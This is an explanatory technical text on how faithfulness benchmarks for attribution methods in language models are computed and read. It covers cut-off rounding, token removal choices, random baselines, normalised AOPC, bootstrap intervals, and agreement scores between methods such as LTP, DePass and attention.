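Percentages of a short prompt rarely come to a whole number of tokens. Ten per cent of the Audible prompt is 0.4 tokens, so a program has to remove either none or one. The rounding rule changes the example's total even when the model and ranking stay the same. The totals here use cut-offs of 10% to 90% and assume that the model gives "Amazon" zero probability when the prompt is empty. Rounding up turns both 80% and 90% into four tokens, which raises the total from 60.8 to 71.3. Rounding down turns 10% and 20% into zero tokens, and the total falls to 26.8.

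The rounding problem shrinks as texts get longer, but text length varies widely between datasets. In the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, the average length ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another, so a 1% cut-off is a fraction of a token in the first and about 48 tokens in the second. For a dataset like Known 1000, using every whole number of tokens from 1 to n − 1 avoids rounding and takes few runs.

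"Area under the curve" can also mean the area given by the usual trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines and includes both ends, K = 0 and K = n. With the same invented probabilities, this gives a disruption of 13.8, a recovery of 59.4 and a total of 45.6. The random average is still zero, but even a perfect method could not get disruption below 12.5 on a four-token prompt, because the curve starts at the full probability. Scores from two benchmarks can therefore differ by 15 points solely because the benchmarks compute the area differently.

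A fine grid takes a lot of computation on long texts. Each cut-off takes two runs of the model, so ten cut-offs, ten rankings and 1,000 reviews take 200,000 runs, in addition to computing the attributions. Researchers who care mostly about the first few tokens may learn more from a few small cut-offs, reported separately, than from an area that combines them with larger ones.

### What to put in place of a removed token

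Replacing a token with a zero vector preserves word order, so any change in the output comes from the missing word and the blank. Jantsch and colleagues use zeros to stay comparable with earlier work, and they acknowledge that the model may react to the unusual input. Zeros may also favour methods such as integrated gradients, which usually measures a token's influence by comparison with a vector of zeros. The benchmark then tests almost exactly the change that the method was built to explain.

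Hong and colleagues delete tokens, so the model's input contains only real tokens. But the remaining words become adjacent and can form a different statement or a broken one. If only its top-ranked token is kept, the Audible prompt becomes "Audible.com", which a model would more likely continue with "is" than with "Amazon", so the low probability of "Amazon" partly reflects grammar.

Another option is a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word. This makes sense for BERT, an older model that DeYoung and colleagues used in several of their tests, because BERT was trained to fill in masked words. Most chat models learned by predicting the next word and never saw such a symbol in training, so a mask token has no clear advantage over zeros for them.

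The last word of a prompt is a special case because a language model predicts the next token from its internal state at the final position. If researchers replace "by" with zeros, the model has to predict "Amazon" from a position that holds no word, whereas if they delete "by", it predicts from "owned". With zeros, a method might lower its disruption score by ranking the last word highly, and attention methods that start from the last token may tend to do that. Scoring the prompt again with its last word left unchanged would show how large this effect is.

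### Which tokens can be removed

On Known 1000, Jantsch and colleagues let any token in the prompt be removed except special tokens, such as the marker that many models place at the start of a text. This exception matters because attention methods often give the marker a high score. In the "capital of France" example from Hong and colleagues, attention rollout gives it 0.35, more than twice the score of any word. If the marker were removable, it would be the first token removed under rollout's ranking, even though it has no meaning. This might even improve rollout's result, since blanking the marker could disturb the model regardless of the prompt's content.

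Limiting removal to the passage or review, as Jantsch and colleagues do on SQuAD and IMDb, also keeps the test focused on the evidence. If the question could be removed, a method could lower the probability of "1889" by removing the question and leaving the date in the passage. This wouldn't be an error, since the model does rely on the question, but the test would no longer show whether the method can find the evidence. Making the whole prompt removable is better for studying how the instructions or the question's wording influence an answer.

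The choice also changes how many tokens a percentage represents. If a prompt has a 150-token passage and 50 tokens of instructions and question, the top 10% is 15 tokens when only the passage counts and 20 when the whole prompt does.

### Probability or logit

Researchers can record the target's logit at each step instead of its probability. The model converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

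$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities. If removing a word lowered every logit by 2, the model's behavior would not change, but a score based only on the target's logit would show a loss. Using the target's probability avoids this problem and measures how likely the model is to give the answer, which a user could observe.

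The target's probability is a weak measure when the model is very confident, because it barely changes even when the logits do. Suppose that only two answers are possible. Reducing the target's logit lead over its rival from 6 to 4 lowers its probability from 0.998 to 0.982, or 1.6 percentage points. Reducing the lead from 2 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50, or 38 points. The difference between the target's logit and its strongest rival's is a reasonable compromise, since it ignores shifts that affect both equally and remains sensitive at high confidence.

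Jantsch and colleagues attribute the target's logit but measure its probability in their benchmark. They stop at the logit partly because the gradient through the softmax nearly vanishes for confident predictions, and partly because an error at that step would spread through the rest of the calculation. Scoring by probability is the stricter test of such a method because probability also depends on rival answers, which the method doesn't account for.

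### Signed or absolute scores

A method with signed scores might give "superb" +0.5, "weird" −0.4 and "good" +0.3 for the target "Positive" (invented numbers). The top two words are "superb" and "good" by signed score, but "superb" and "weird" by absolute value. The effects of removing "superb" and "weird" partly cancel out, because losing "superb" lowers the probability of "Positive" and losing "weird" raises it.

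The disruption score is higher the more the target's probability falls, so the signed ranking is the natural one to use. An absolute ranking orders words by how much they mattered in either direction, so a fair test of it would count rises in probability as well as falls. Hong and colleagues compare signed and absolute versions of their scores, but only for attention heads and neurons, not for input tokens.

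With signed scores, recovery can exceed 100%. If a method ranks all the praise in a review first, the model may be more confident when given only the praise than when given the full review. Jantsch and colleagues saw the same effect when they restored parts of the model rather than parts of the input. On one task, the target's probability rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as they restored the parts that opposed the answer. Methods without signed scores can't distinguish praise from criticism, which probably lowers their results on reviews.

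### Comparing with random rankings

Even with symmetric cut-offs, researchers need to run random rankings, because only the total should average zero for these rankings. A disruption score of 80 is slightly better than random if random removal leaves 85% of the target's probability, but much worse than random if it leaves 15%.

One random ordering per text can be misleading when there are few texts. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their random results over 10 runs, while Jantsch and colleagues report running each experiment once. Across 1,000 reviews, the differences between random orderings should largely average out. Four-word prompts have only 24 possible rankings and 16 subsets of words, so researchers can compute the random average exactly instead of sampling.

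Averages can also hide how often a method beats chance. Chan and colleagues (2022) proposed diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a faithfulness score rates a real attribution above a random one for the same text. Zhao and Aletras computed it for five attribution methods on four datasets, using cut-offs from 1% to 50%. Average diagnosticity was 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, so the random attribution did at least as well in most comparisons. Ties may explain part of this, because a tie counts as a failure and setting negative drops to zero makes ties more likely. Still, these results are a reason to report how often a method beats a random ranking on individual texts, as well as its average margin.

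### Measuring the probability with no text left

The other control is the target's probability after all the removable text is deleted. This is usually close to zero for factual prompts. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, removing the whole prompt left 0.9% of the original probability. It can be much higher for passages and reviews, because the model may have learned the answer in training or be biased towards one label.

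Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.90 with a review and 0.60 without it. A method that keeps only the top-ranked words and gets 0.75 has a recovery score of 83%, but 0.60 of that 0.75 was there before the model saw a word of the review. Zhao and Aletras correct for this with a formula from Carton and colleagues (2020). Leaving aside their rule for negative drops, and writing p₀ for the probability with no text, it simplifies to:

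$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = \frac{p(y\mid T_K) - p_0}{p(y\mid x) - p_0}$$

The review now scores (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 50%, since the selected words restored half of what the full review added. Comprehensiveness uses the same denominator. This can't change the order of methods on a single text, because it rescales all their totals by the same factor. It can change their order across a dataset, because texts that the model depends on less now count for more.

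The correction becomes unreliable when the text barely changes the model's output. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.62 with the review and 0.60 without it, the denominator is 0.02, and a chance change of 0.01 in the output moves the score by 50 percentage points. A few such texts can dominate an average. It is safer to set a minimum gap between the two probabilities, exclude texts that fall below it, and report how many were excluded. Disruption can also push the probability below its empty-text value. If a method removes all the praise from a mixed review and leaves "weird casting" behind, the probability of "Positive" may fall below 0.60, and the normalised comprehensiveness will then exceed 100%.

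## Reading a published results table

The main results table of Jantsch and colleagues compares nine attribution methods and a random ranking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version below shows only the totals (recovery minus disruption, so higher is better) for four of the methods. LTP (Layer-wise Target Propagation) is the team's own method. Mean attention is the attention from the last token to each word, averaged across layers. The figures in brackets give each method's lead over the random ranking and are not in the original table.

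| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 (+10.65) | 72.40 (+70.65) | 11.53 (+10.04) |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 (+6.01) | 61.61 (+59.86) | 11.12 (+9.63) |
| DePass | 16.28 (+7.72) | 59.16 (+57.41) | −15.84 (−17.33) |
| LTP | 28.09 (+19.53) | 74.78 (+73.03) | 30.17 (+28.68) |

LTP has the highest total in every column, but it leads on both halves of the score, disruption and recovery, only on IMDb. On Known 1000, removing the words that last-layer attention ranks highest leaves 5.26% of the target's probability, slightly less than the 5.79% for LTP. On SQuAD, mean attention also has a slightly lower disruption score than LTP, 17.06 against 17.73. LTP's totals are still higher because of its recovery scores, such as 33.88 on Known 1000, where the next best method scores 25.78. On these two datasets, plain attention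 is about as good as LTP at finding the words whose loss destroys an answer, but LTP is better at finding a small set of words that preserves it.

### Start with the random row

With symmetric cut-offs, a random ranking should total zero on average, but here it totals 8.56 on Known 1000. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because the random total was between 6.71 and 9.79 for all six models that Jantsch and colleagues tested on this dataset.

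The random total is the baseline for judging the other methods. Input×gradient, which the short table leaves out, totals 8.69 on Known 1000, only 0.13 points better than chance. Attention rollout totals 2.46, which is positive but worse than chance. Subtracting the random total from each method's total leaves the differences between methods unchanged but changes their ratios. For example, LTP's total is 1.7 times that of DePass before the subtraction and 2.5 times afterwards.

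Rounding is the most likely reason the random total is high on short prompts and close to zero on passages and reviews. Suppose a prompt has eight tokens, the cut-offs run from 10% to 90%, and the program rounds up. Then 90% is 7.2 tokens, which rounds up to eight, the whole prompt. At that cut-off, every ranking has a disruption near 0 and a recovery of 100, which adds about 11 points to every total. In a 150-token passage, 90% is exactly 135 tokens, so rounding adds nothing.

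A cut-off of 100% would also raise the random total, but it fits the numbers less well. Mean attention leaves an average of about 17% of the target's probability after removing only part of a SQuAD passage, so removing the whole passage probably leaves no more than that. One cut-off of 100% among ten would therefore add at least 8 points to the random total on SQuAD, but that total is only 1.75.

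The team's code is on GitHub, so readers can check which cut-offs it uses and how it converts percentages into numbers of tokens. If the code sometimes removes the whole prompt, this adds the same amount to every method's total, and subtracting the random total removes the error exactly. If it uses more high cut-offs than low ones, the error depends on the ranking, and the subtraction removes it only approximately.

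### Why the IMDb scores are close together

On IMDb, removing random words leaves 84.44% of the target's probability on average, and keeping only random words leaves 85.93%. The model evidently stays confident about most reviews even when much of the text is missing, which leaves little room for a good method to improve on chance. LTP lowers disruption to 69.34, only 15 points below chance, compared with 33 points below chance on SQuAD. A 10-point gap may therefore mean more on IMDb than on SQuAD.

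The high scores could be due to redundant evidence, where a review contains enough praise that the model still classifies it as positive after losing several phrases. They could also be due to a label bias in the prompt, which would lead the model to answer "Positive" with little reliance on those phrases.

To distinguish redundancy from a bias towards "Positive", researchers can blank out the whole review, record the probability of each label, and plot separate disruption curves for positive and negative reviews. If the reviews are redundant, both curves should stay high until most of the text is gone, then drop. If the model is biased towards "Positive", the curve for positive reviews should stay high to the end, while the curve for negative reviews should fall early. A further check would be to reorder or reword the labels in the prompt. The published results don't separate the positive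 and negative halves of the sample or include a blank review.

However, label bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With every word removed from the reviews, the correct label's probability would average at most about 0.5, because the sample has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If the model starts out nearly certain of the right label, an average of 84% means the remaining words still carry a good deal of evidence.

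DePass does worse than chance on IMDb. Its disruption score of 85.49 is close to random, but its recovery score is only 69.65, so its top-ranked words support the label less well than words picked at random. However, a ranking must contain information about the words to score this far below chance. If the cut-offs are symmetric, reversing a ranking swaps its two scores, so the reversed DePass ranking would total about 16, higher than every method in the table except LTP. Similarly, Information Flow Routes totals −42.95 on IMDb with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its reversed ranking would total about 43, higher than every method tested on that model.

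A result like this is a reason to look at individual reviews before concluding that the method is bad. The cause could be a sign error or a tendency to rank punctuation and other uninformative tokens first. DePass may also do worse on mixed reviews because, as Hong and colleagues describe it, it uses a softmax to divide each neuron's output among the input tokens, and softmax shares are always positive. A complaint that lowered a neuron's activation therefore still gets a small share of the credit for its output. This would make praise and criticism harder to tell apart, but it would probably push the total towards zero instead of far below it.

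### Check the claim against the other models

Beneath their main table, Jantsch and colleagues claim that LTP "consistently achieves the highest faithfulness across datasets", and in the text they add that the ordering is the same for five other models. Their appendix has the numbers to check this. Each cell below gives LTP's total, then the best competing method's total.

| Model | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
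|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.09, last-layer attention 19.57 | 74.78, mean attention 72.40 | 30.17, last-layer attention 11.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.81, last-layer attention 22.32 | 32.35, mean attention 27.87 | 26.32, mean attention 31.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.83, DePass 20.50 | 81.93, mean attention 79.86 | not reported |
| Mistral-7B | 36.07, integrated gradients 28.42 | 62.91, mean attention 55.21 | not reported |
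| Qwen2.5-32B | 31.03, last-layer attention 21.55 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-2 Large | 18.23, DePass 13.05 | not reported | not reported |

LTP wins ten of the twelve comparisons and comes second in the other two. This is a strong record, but "consistently" overstates it, because mean attention wins on IMDb with Llama-2-7B and DePass wins on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B.

LTP's one loss in twelve comparisons is important because it is on IMDb, the only dataset tested where the evidence is spread over many words. The team's main argument for LTP is that it alone stays faithful on such data. They report IMDb results for only two models. LTP leads by 18 points on Llama-3.1-8B but trails mean attention by more than 5 on Llama-2-7B. The claim that every competing method degrades sharply on reviews therefore holds only for Llama-3.1-8B.

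The order of the other methods also changes from model to model. Integrated gradients ranks second on Known 1000 with Mistral-7B, but with Qwen3-4B it totals 8.63, barely above the random baseline's 8.12. On SQuAD it drops from 61.61 with Llama-3.1-8B to 8.60 with Qwen3-4B, while mean attention rises from 72.40 to 79.86. DePass ranks first on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B but falls below chance with Qwen2.5-32B. A method chosen from the main table could therefore perform much worse on another model.

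Mean attention ranks second to LTP on SQuAD for all four models the team tested, although it ignores the target and uses only attention weights that the model already computes. LTP leads it by about 2 to 8 points. It is hard to judge whether that lead justifies the extra computation, because the team timed LTP only against DePass and activation patching, which are both slow on long inputs. On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452, about 42 times as long. The timings don't include attention or gradient methods, which would be hard to beat on speed.

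### Single runs and settings chosen on the test data

Jantsch and colleagues report results from a single run, with no error bars. Most of the methods (attention, gradients and LTP) involve no random choices, so running them again on the same texts should give almost the same scores. The choice of texts is a larger source of uncertainty, which a second run on the same texts wouldn't measure.

The paper appears to report two different results for one configuration. The main table gives LTP a total of 30.17 on IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An appendix table on the effect of LTP's settings gives 38.26 for the same model, dataset and default configuration. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

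A different sample of reviews probably doesn't explain the 8-point difference. Even if LTP's total had a standard deviation of 60 points across reviews, two independent samples of 1,000 reviews would usually differ by about 3 points, and a difference of 8 would be rare. Something else may have changed between the two runs, such as the prompt, the cut-offs or the rounding. LTP's 18-point lead on IMDb would survive an error of this size if the other methods' scores stayed the same. But those scores might change too, and 38.26 can't be compared with the ones in the main table. On SQuAD, where LTP leads by only 2.38 points, an unexplained change of 8 would be enough to reverse the order.

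The settings are weights that control how LTP divides credit among the paths through the model. In an attention head, the value path carries content from one token to another, and the query and key paths determine how much attention each token gets. Neurons similarly have one path that carries content and another that acts as a gate. A parameter p sets the share of credit that goes to the content paths, so p = 1 ignores the query, key and gate paths, and p = 0 uses only them. The default is 0.5.

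The team justifies this default mathematically. Each of these operations multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If an output is a × b and each factor gets full credit for the product, the total credit is twice the output. The two shares therefore have to add up to one, and without a reason to favour either factor, an equal split is the natural choice. The team also tested a range of other values and presents the results as after-the-fact support for the choice.

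Those runs used Known 1000 and IMDb, two of the datasets in the main comparison. The team had merged the test and development sets, so no separate data were left to confirm the choice. Researchers normally choose settings on development data and use test data only for the final score, because a setting that does best on one sample may do so partly by chance.

In this case the benefit from tuning was probably small. On IMDb, the total is 36.78 at p = 0.4, 38.26 at 0.5 and 37.64 at 0.6, so nearby values would have given about the same result. The team would also have chosen different default weights if it had been maximising the IMDb score, because shifting the balance between queries and keys raises the total to 40.10. However, the published tests vary only LTP's settings. A fair comparison would give similar attention to the settings of integrated gradients, including the number of steps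 and the baseline.

The same runs weaken the team's explanation for LTP's success on reviews, which is that using the control paths alongside the content paths lets scattered evidence accumulate. With the control paths switched off (p = 1), LTP still totals 27.44 on IMDb, against 38.26 with both, so the control paths seem to add about 11 points. DePass, which also follows content through frozen attention weights, is 46 points behind LTP in the main table. Most of that gap must come from something other than the control paths.

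### DePass and PA-LRP in their creators' own tests

DePass looks better in the evaluation that Hong and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. They compared it with three attention methods and three gradient methods on Llama-2-13B-chat, using two datasets, Known 1000 and indirect object identification. In one prompt from the second dataset, Eleanor and Deanna are considering a trip to the mountain, Eleanor wants to give someone a watermelon, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Deanna".

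Hong and colleagues found that, on both datasets, removing the tokens DePass ranked highest reduced the target's probability substantially more than removing the tokens any other method ranked highest. When they kept only the top-ranked tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention methods slightly ahead. The team suggests that attention preserves more of the prompt's broad meaning.

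The two studies' results agree for keeping tokens but not for removing them. On Known 1000 with Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues report a recovery score of 25.45 for DePass, between last-layer attention (24.83) and mean attention (25.78). For removal, DePass has a disruption score of 9.17, and both attention methods do better, with 5.26 and 6.57. The order is the same on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a smaller model from the same family as the one Hong and colleagues used, so model family probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

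The treatment of removed tokens is a more likely explanation for the disagreement. Hong and colleagues delete tokens, whereas Jantsch and colleagues replace them with zeros. Replacing them with zeros may lower the disruption scores of attention methods if those methods rank the last word of the prompt highly. Each team's method scores best under the procedure that team chose. Running both kinds of removal on one model would show how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

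A third method, PA-LRP, has only been tested on reviews under yet another procedure. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) observe that a transformer needs information about the order of its tokens, and that earlier relevance propagation methods gave this information no credit. PA-LRP calculates a share for each token's position and adds it to the token's own score. They compare it with AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) on three models fine-tuned to classify IMDb reviews.

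The paper uses two tests, generation and pruning. In tests of this kind, generation starts from an empty text and adds tokens from most to least relevant, while pruning starts from the full text and removes tokens from least to most relevant. Both keep the most relevant tokens in the text longest, so they are closer to recovery tests than to disruption tests. Each test has two scores, AUAC (the area under the activation curve, where higher is better) and AU-MSE (the area under the squared error, where lower is better). The table gives AU-MSE for the generation test.

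| Fine-tuned model | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Llama-2 7B, quantized | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| Tiny-Llama | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP on all three models. Its AUAC is also higher in every case, but by at most 0.017 (0.796 against 0.779 in the generation test on Llama-2 7B). Two statements in the text don't match the tables. Bakish and colleagues write that their method is better on all metrics, but in the pruning test with Tiny-Llama its error is 4.082, slightly worse than AttnLRP's 4.030. They also report a 51.41% improvement for Tiny-Llama, but that figure is for the position-only version, which ignores the tokens' own relevance. The full method improves on AttnLRP by about 39%.

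The gain also depends on how PA-LRP combines positional information. It keeps a separate positional score for every layer and adds up only the positive ones. Without this step, AUAC on Llama-2 7B falls from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP, so the way of combining the information matters at least as much as the information itself.

These numbers can't be compared with LTP's totals on IMDb, because the scores differ and the models are fine-tuned classifiers, not prompted chat models. A direct comparison of LTP with AttnLRP would be useful, since LTP borrows its treatment of attention from AttnLRP. Jantsch and colleagues don't include AttnLRP or any other relevance propagation method in their main table, so LTP's lead there is only over less closely related methods.

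### Why scores can't be compared across models

LTP's total score on SQuAD is 74.78 with Llama-3.1-8B and 32.35 with Llama-2-7B. This difference doesn't establish that LTP explains Llama-3.1-8B more faithfully. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in a model's output as researchers remove tokens one after another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that its highest and lowest possible values depend on the model, so a higher score on one model doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful explanation.

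Their simplest example has two linear models, each with four inputs. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Because each model only adds up these contributions, they are the true attributions. Yet a method that reports them exactly has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second. On the scale of Jantsch and colleagues, with cut-offs of one, two and three tokens, the totals would be 33 and 73. The method scores higher on the second model only because that model relies mostly on one input.

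Comprehensiveness scores also depend on how the model combines its inputs. Even a perfect attribution method will score lower on a model that treats "superb" and "wonderful" as interchangeable than on one that needs both. The first model's output falls only when both words are removed, while the second's falls when either is. In another pair of examples by Edin and colleagues, the highest possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 for a model of the first kind and 0.925 for one of the second.

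The upper limit on scores also differs between real models. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second. The team found eleven studies in leading venues that compare such scores across models, and thinks their conclusions may need to be re-examined.

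Their remedy is to place each score between the worst and best possible values for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

A method scores 1 if it removes tokens in the best possible order and 0 if it removes them in the worst, with both limits set by a search over possible orders. Trying every order is practical only for very short texts, since even 12 tokens can be ordered in 479 million ways. For longer texts, the team uses beam search, which builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B × N² runs of the model for N tokens. With B = 5, a 100-token text took around a minute on BERT, and a 512-token text took ten minutes. B = 5 was enough for most of the datasets, but AG-News needed B = 1,000.

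Edin and colleagues tested this on twelve models and five datasets, including IMDb. Normalising changed which models looked most faithful, but mostly didn't change how the attribution methods ranked on each model. On IMDb, the rank correlations between normalised and ordinary comprehensiveness were 0.99 for ranking methods and 0.93 for ranking models, where 1 means an identical order. On AG-News, they were 0.90 and 0.25. Comparing methods within one column of the main LTP table is therefore probably safe without normalisation, though the team warns that it hasn't tested enough models and tasks to be sure.

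Some differences between models remain after normalising. On long Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model trained on IMDb and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. The team suspects that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions behind current attribution methods, such as that each word acts independently.

The highest SQuAD total a method could reach seems to differ between the two models. Mean attention also falls, from 72.40 on Llama-3.1-8B to 27.87 on Llama-2-7B. Keeping only LTP's top-ranked tokens preserves 92.51% of the target's probability on the first model and 36.08% on the second. Llama-2-7B may just perform poorly on a passage full of zeros, whichever words remain. Subtracting the random total wouldn't help much, because it corrects for chance but not for the difference in maximum score.

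Normalising would take a lot of compute on SQuAD, where a 150-token passage would need more than 100,000 runs for each limit even with B = 5. It would take much less on Known 1000. An eight-token prompt has 40,320 possible orders, but the score of each order depends only on the subsets of tokens it passes through, and there are only 256 subsets. Running the model on all 256 is enough to calculate the exact limits.

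### Testing whether a small gap is real

On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, LTP beats mean attention by 74.78 to 72.40, a gap of 2.38 points. It could reflect a real advantage, or LTP could have been lucky in the questions that happened to be in the dataset. The paper gives no error bars or scores for individual questions, so readers can't tell. Someone with the individual scores could find out with a paired bootstrap:

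1. For each question, subtract the total of mean attention from the total of LTP. The average of these differences is 2.38.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the list of differences, with replacement, so that some questions appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Record the average of the new sample.
4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% interval for the gap.

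If the interval excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be an accident of which questions were in the dataset.

Working with differences matters because both methods are scored on the same questions. If the model can already answer a question from its training, both methods will score low on it, and subtraction removes most of this shared effect. If each method's total has a standard deviation of 40 points across questions and the correlation between them is 0.7, the differences have a standard deviation of about 31 points. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give 57 points and an interval almost twice as wide.

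The interval depends heavily on the number of questions, which the paper doesn't give for SQuAD after filtering. With a standard deviation of 31 and 500 questions, it would run from about −0.3 to 5.1, so the order of the two methods would be uncertain. With 5,000 questions, it would run from about 1.5 to 3.2, and LTP's lead would be clear. On IMDb, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the 18-point lead across 1,000 reviews.

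In SQuAD, several questions often share a passage, so their scores aren't independent. If LTP does well on a passage about the Eiffel Tower, it may do well on all five questions about it, and those scores provide less information than scores on five questions about different passages. Drawing whole passages at random, with all their questions, accounts for this and usually gives a wider confidence interval.

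The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A narrow interval around 2.38 would show that LTP beats mean attention on questions like these, with this model, prompt, list of cut-offs and method of removal. It would not cover whatever made LTP's IMDb total differ by 8 points between two tables in the same paper. To measure that kind of uncertainty, researchers have to repeat the benchmark with other reasonable choices, such as deleting tokens instead of blanking them, and see whether the methods keep the same order.

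## Measuring disagreement between methods

In Jantsch and colleagues' main table, mean attention and integrated gradients have almost the same total on IMDb. They may still pick out different words in the same review, because each total depends only on how the model reacts to that method's own ranking. A disagreement score compares the two sets of attributions directly.

### Six agreement scores

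For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanations. Most said that two explanations disagree if they have different top features (21 people), give those features different signs (19) or put them in a different order (18). Sixteen were also concerned with the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. All but one thought that the raw values from different methods can't be compared. LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a simple model, while SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, returns shares of the output. The team therefore based its six scores on order and sign alone.

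Four of the scores compare each method's top k features, ranked by absolute value. Suppose a model labels a film review positive and k is 3. In order, Method A's top words are "superb" (+), "short" (−) and "too" (−), and Method B's are "superb" (+), "short" (+) and "movie" (+).

| Score | Share of the top k words that have | Words that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | A place in both lists | superb, short | 2/3 |
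| Rank agreement | The same position in both lists | superb, short | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | A place in both lists and the same sign | superb | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same position and the same sign | superb | 1/3 |

All four metrics range from 0 to 1. They measure agreement, although papers often present them under the heading of disagreement, so a low value means high disagreement.

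Feature agreement and rank agreement both miss the most important difference in this example, which is that "short" counts against the film according to A but in its favour according to B. Sign agreement detects this difference, but it makes little sense for attention methods, whose scores have no sign. If a program treats those scores as positive, it can count every complaint in a positive review as a disagreement.

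A disruption test that removes words in order of signed score would remove "short" second under method B but near the end under method A. So two methods can share most of their top features and still produce quite different altered texts.

The other two scores compare the order of a chosen set of features, or of all the features. Take the four words "superb", "short", "too" and "movie". A puts them in that order, and B swaps the last two. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, which here is five out of six, or 0.83. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient:

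$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between a word's two positions and n is the number of words. "Too" and "movie" each move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

For random orderings, rank correlation averages 0 and pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5, so a pairwise score of 0.55 is barely better than chance. Many papers use a third measure, Kendall's τ, which equals 2 × (pairwise rank agreement) − 1 if there are no ties. In the example above, τ is 0.67.

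### How k and text length change the result

Suppose that A's fourth word is "movie" (+) and B's is "too" (−). The scores then depend on k as follows:

| k | Feature | Rank | Sign | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A paper could report either perfect agreement or a signed rank agreement of 0.25 for the same two attributions. Their feature agreement falls at k = 3 and recovers at k = 4, so a single value of k can be misleading. Feature agreement is 1 for any two methods once k reaches the length of the text.

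Short texts also produce overlap by chance. If a text has n words, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of k/n. In the four-word Audible prompt, any two lists of three words must share at least two, so a feature agreement of 2/3 is the lowest possible value. One way to allow for this is to rescale the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

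| Text | Words | Chance agreement at k = 3 | Corrected value of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audible prompt | 4 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| Longer factual prompt | 8 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Short film review | 54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Setting k to a percentage of the text keeps chance feature agreement the same at every length, apart from rounding. Chance rank agreement still depends on length, because it averages 1/n for random rankings whatever the value of k. The Known 1000 and IMDb averages therefore need separate random baselines, as the disruption and recovery scores do.

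### How much methods disagree on text

Krishna and colleagues applied the six scores to four datasets: two tables of personal records, a collection of news sentences and a set of images. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling method for Shapley values), plain gradients, input×gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The text experiment used one model, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads word by word), which sorted the sentences into four topics.

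Krishna and colleagues set k, the number of top features compared, to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1, which they interpret as disagreement on more than 90% of the top features. That overstates the disagreement, because a word ranked fifth by one method and sixth by the other also lowers rank agreement. The average sentence has about 44 words, so random rankings would score only about 0.02.

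The other scores show less disagreement. Plain gradients and input×gradient had a feature agreement of 0.61, against about 0.25 by chance. LIME's rank correlations with other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. The methods evidently found some of the same words but rarely gave them the same rank.

*Order in the Court* (Neely et al., 2021) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on five language datasets. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Two of the datasets, IMDb and SST-2, contain film reviews or sentences from them. In the other three, MNLI, SNLI and Quora, a model judges how two sentences or questions are related.

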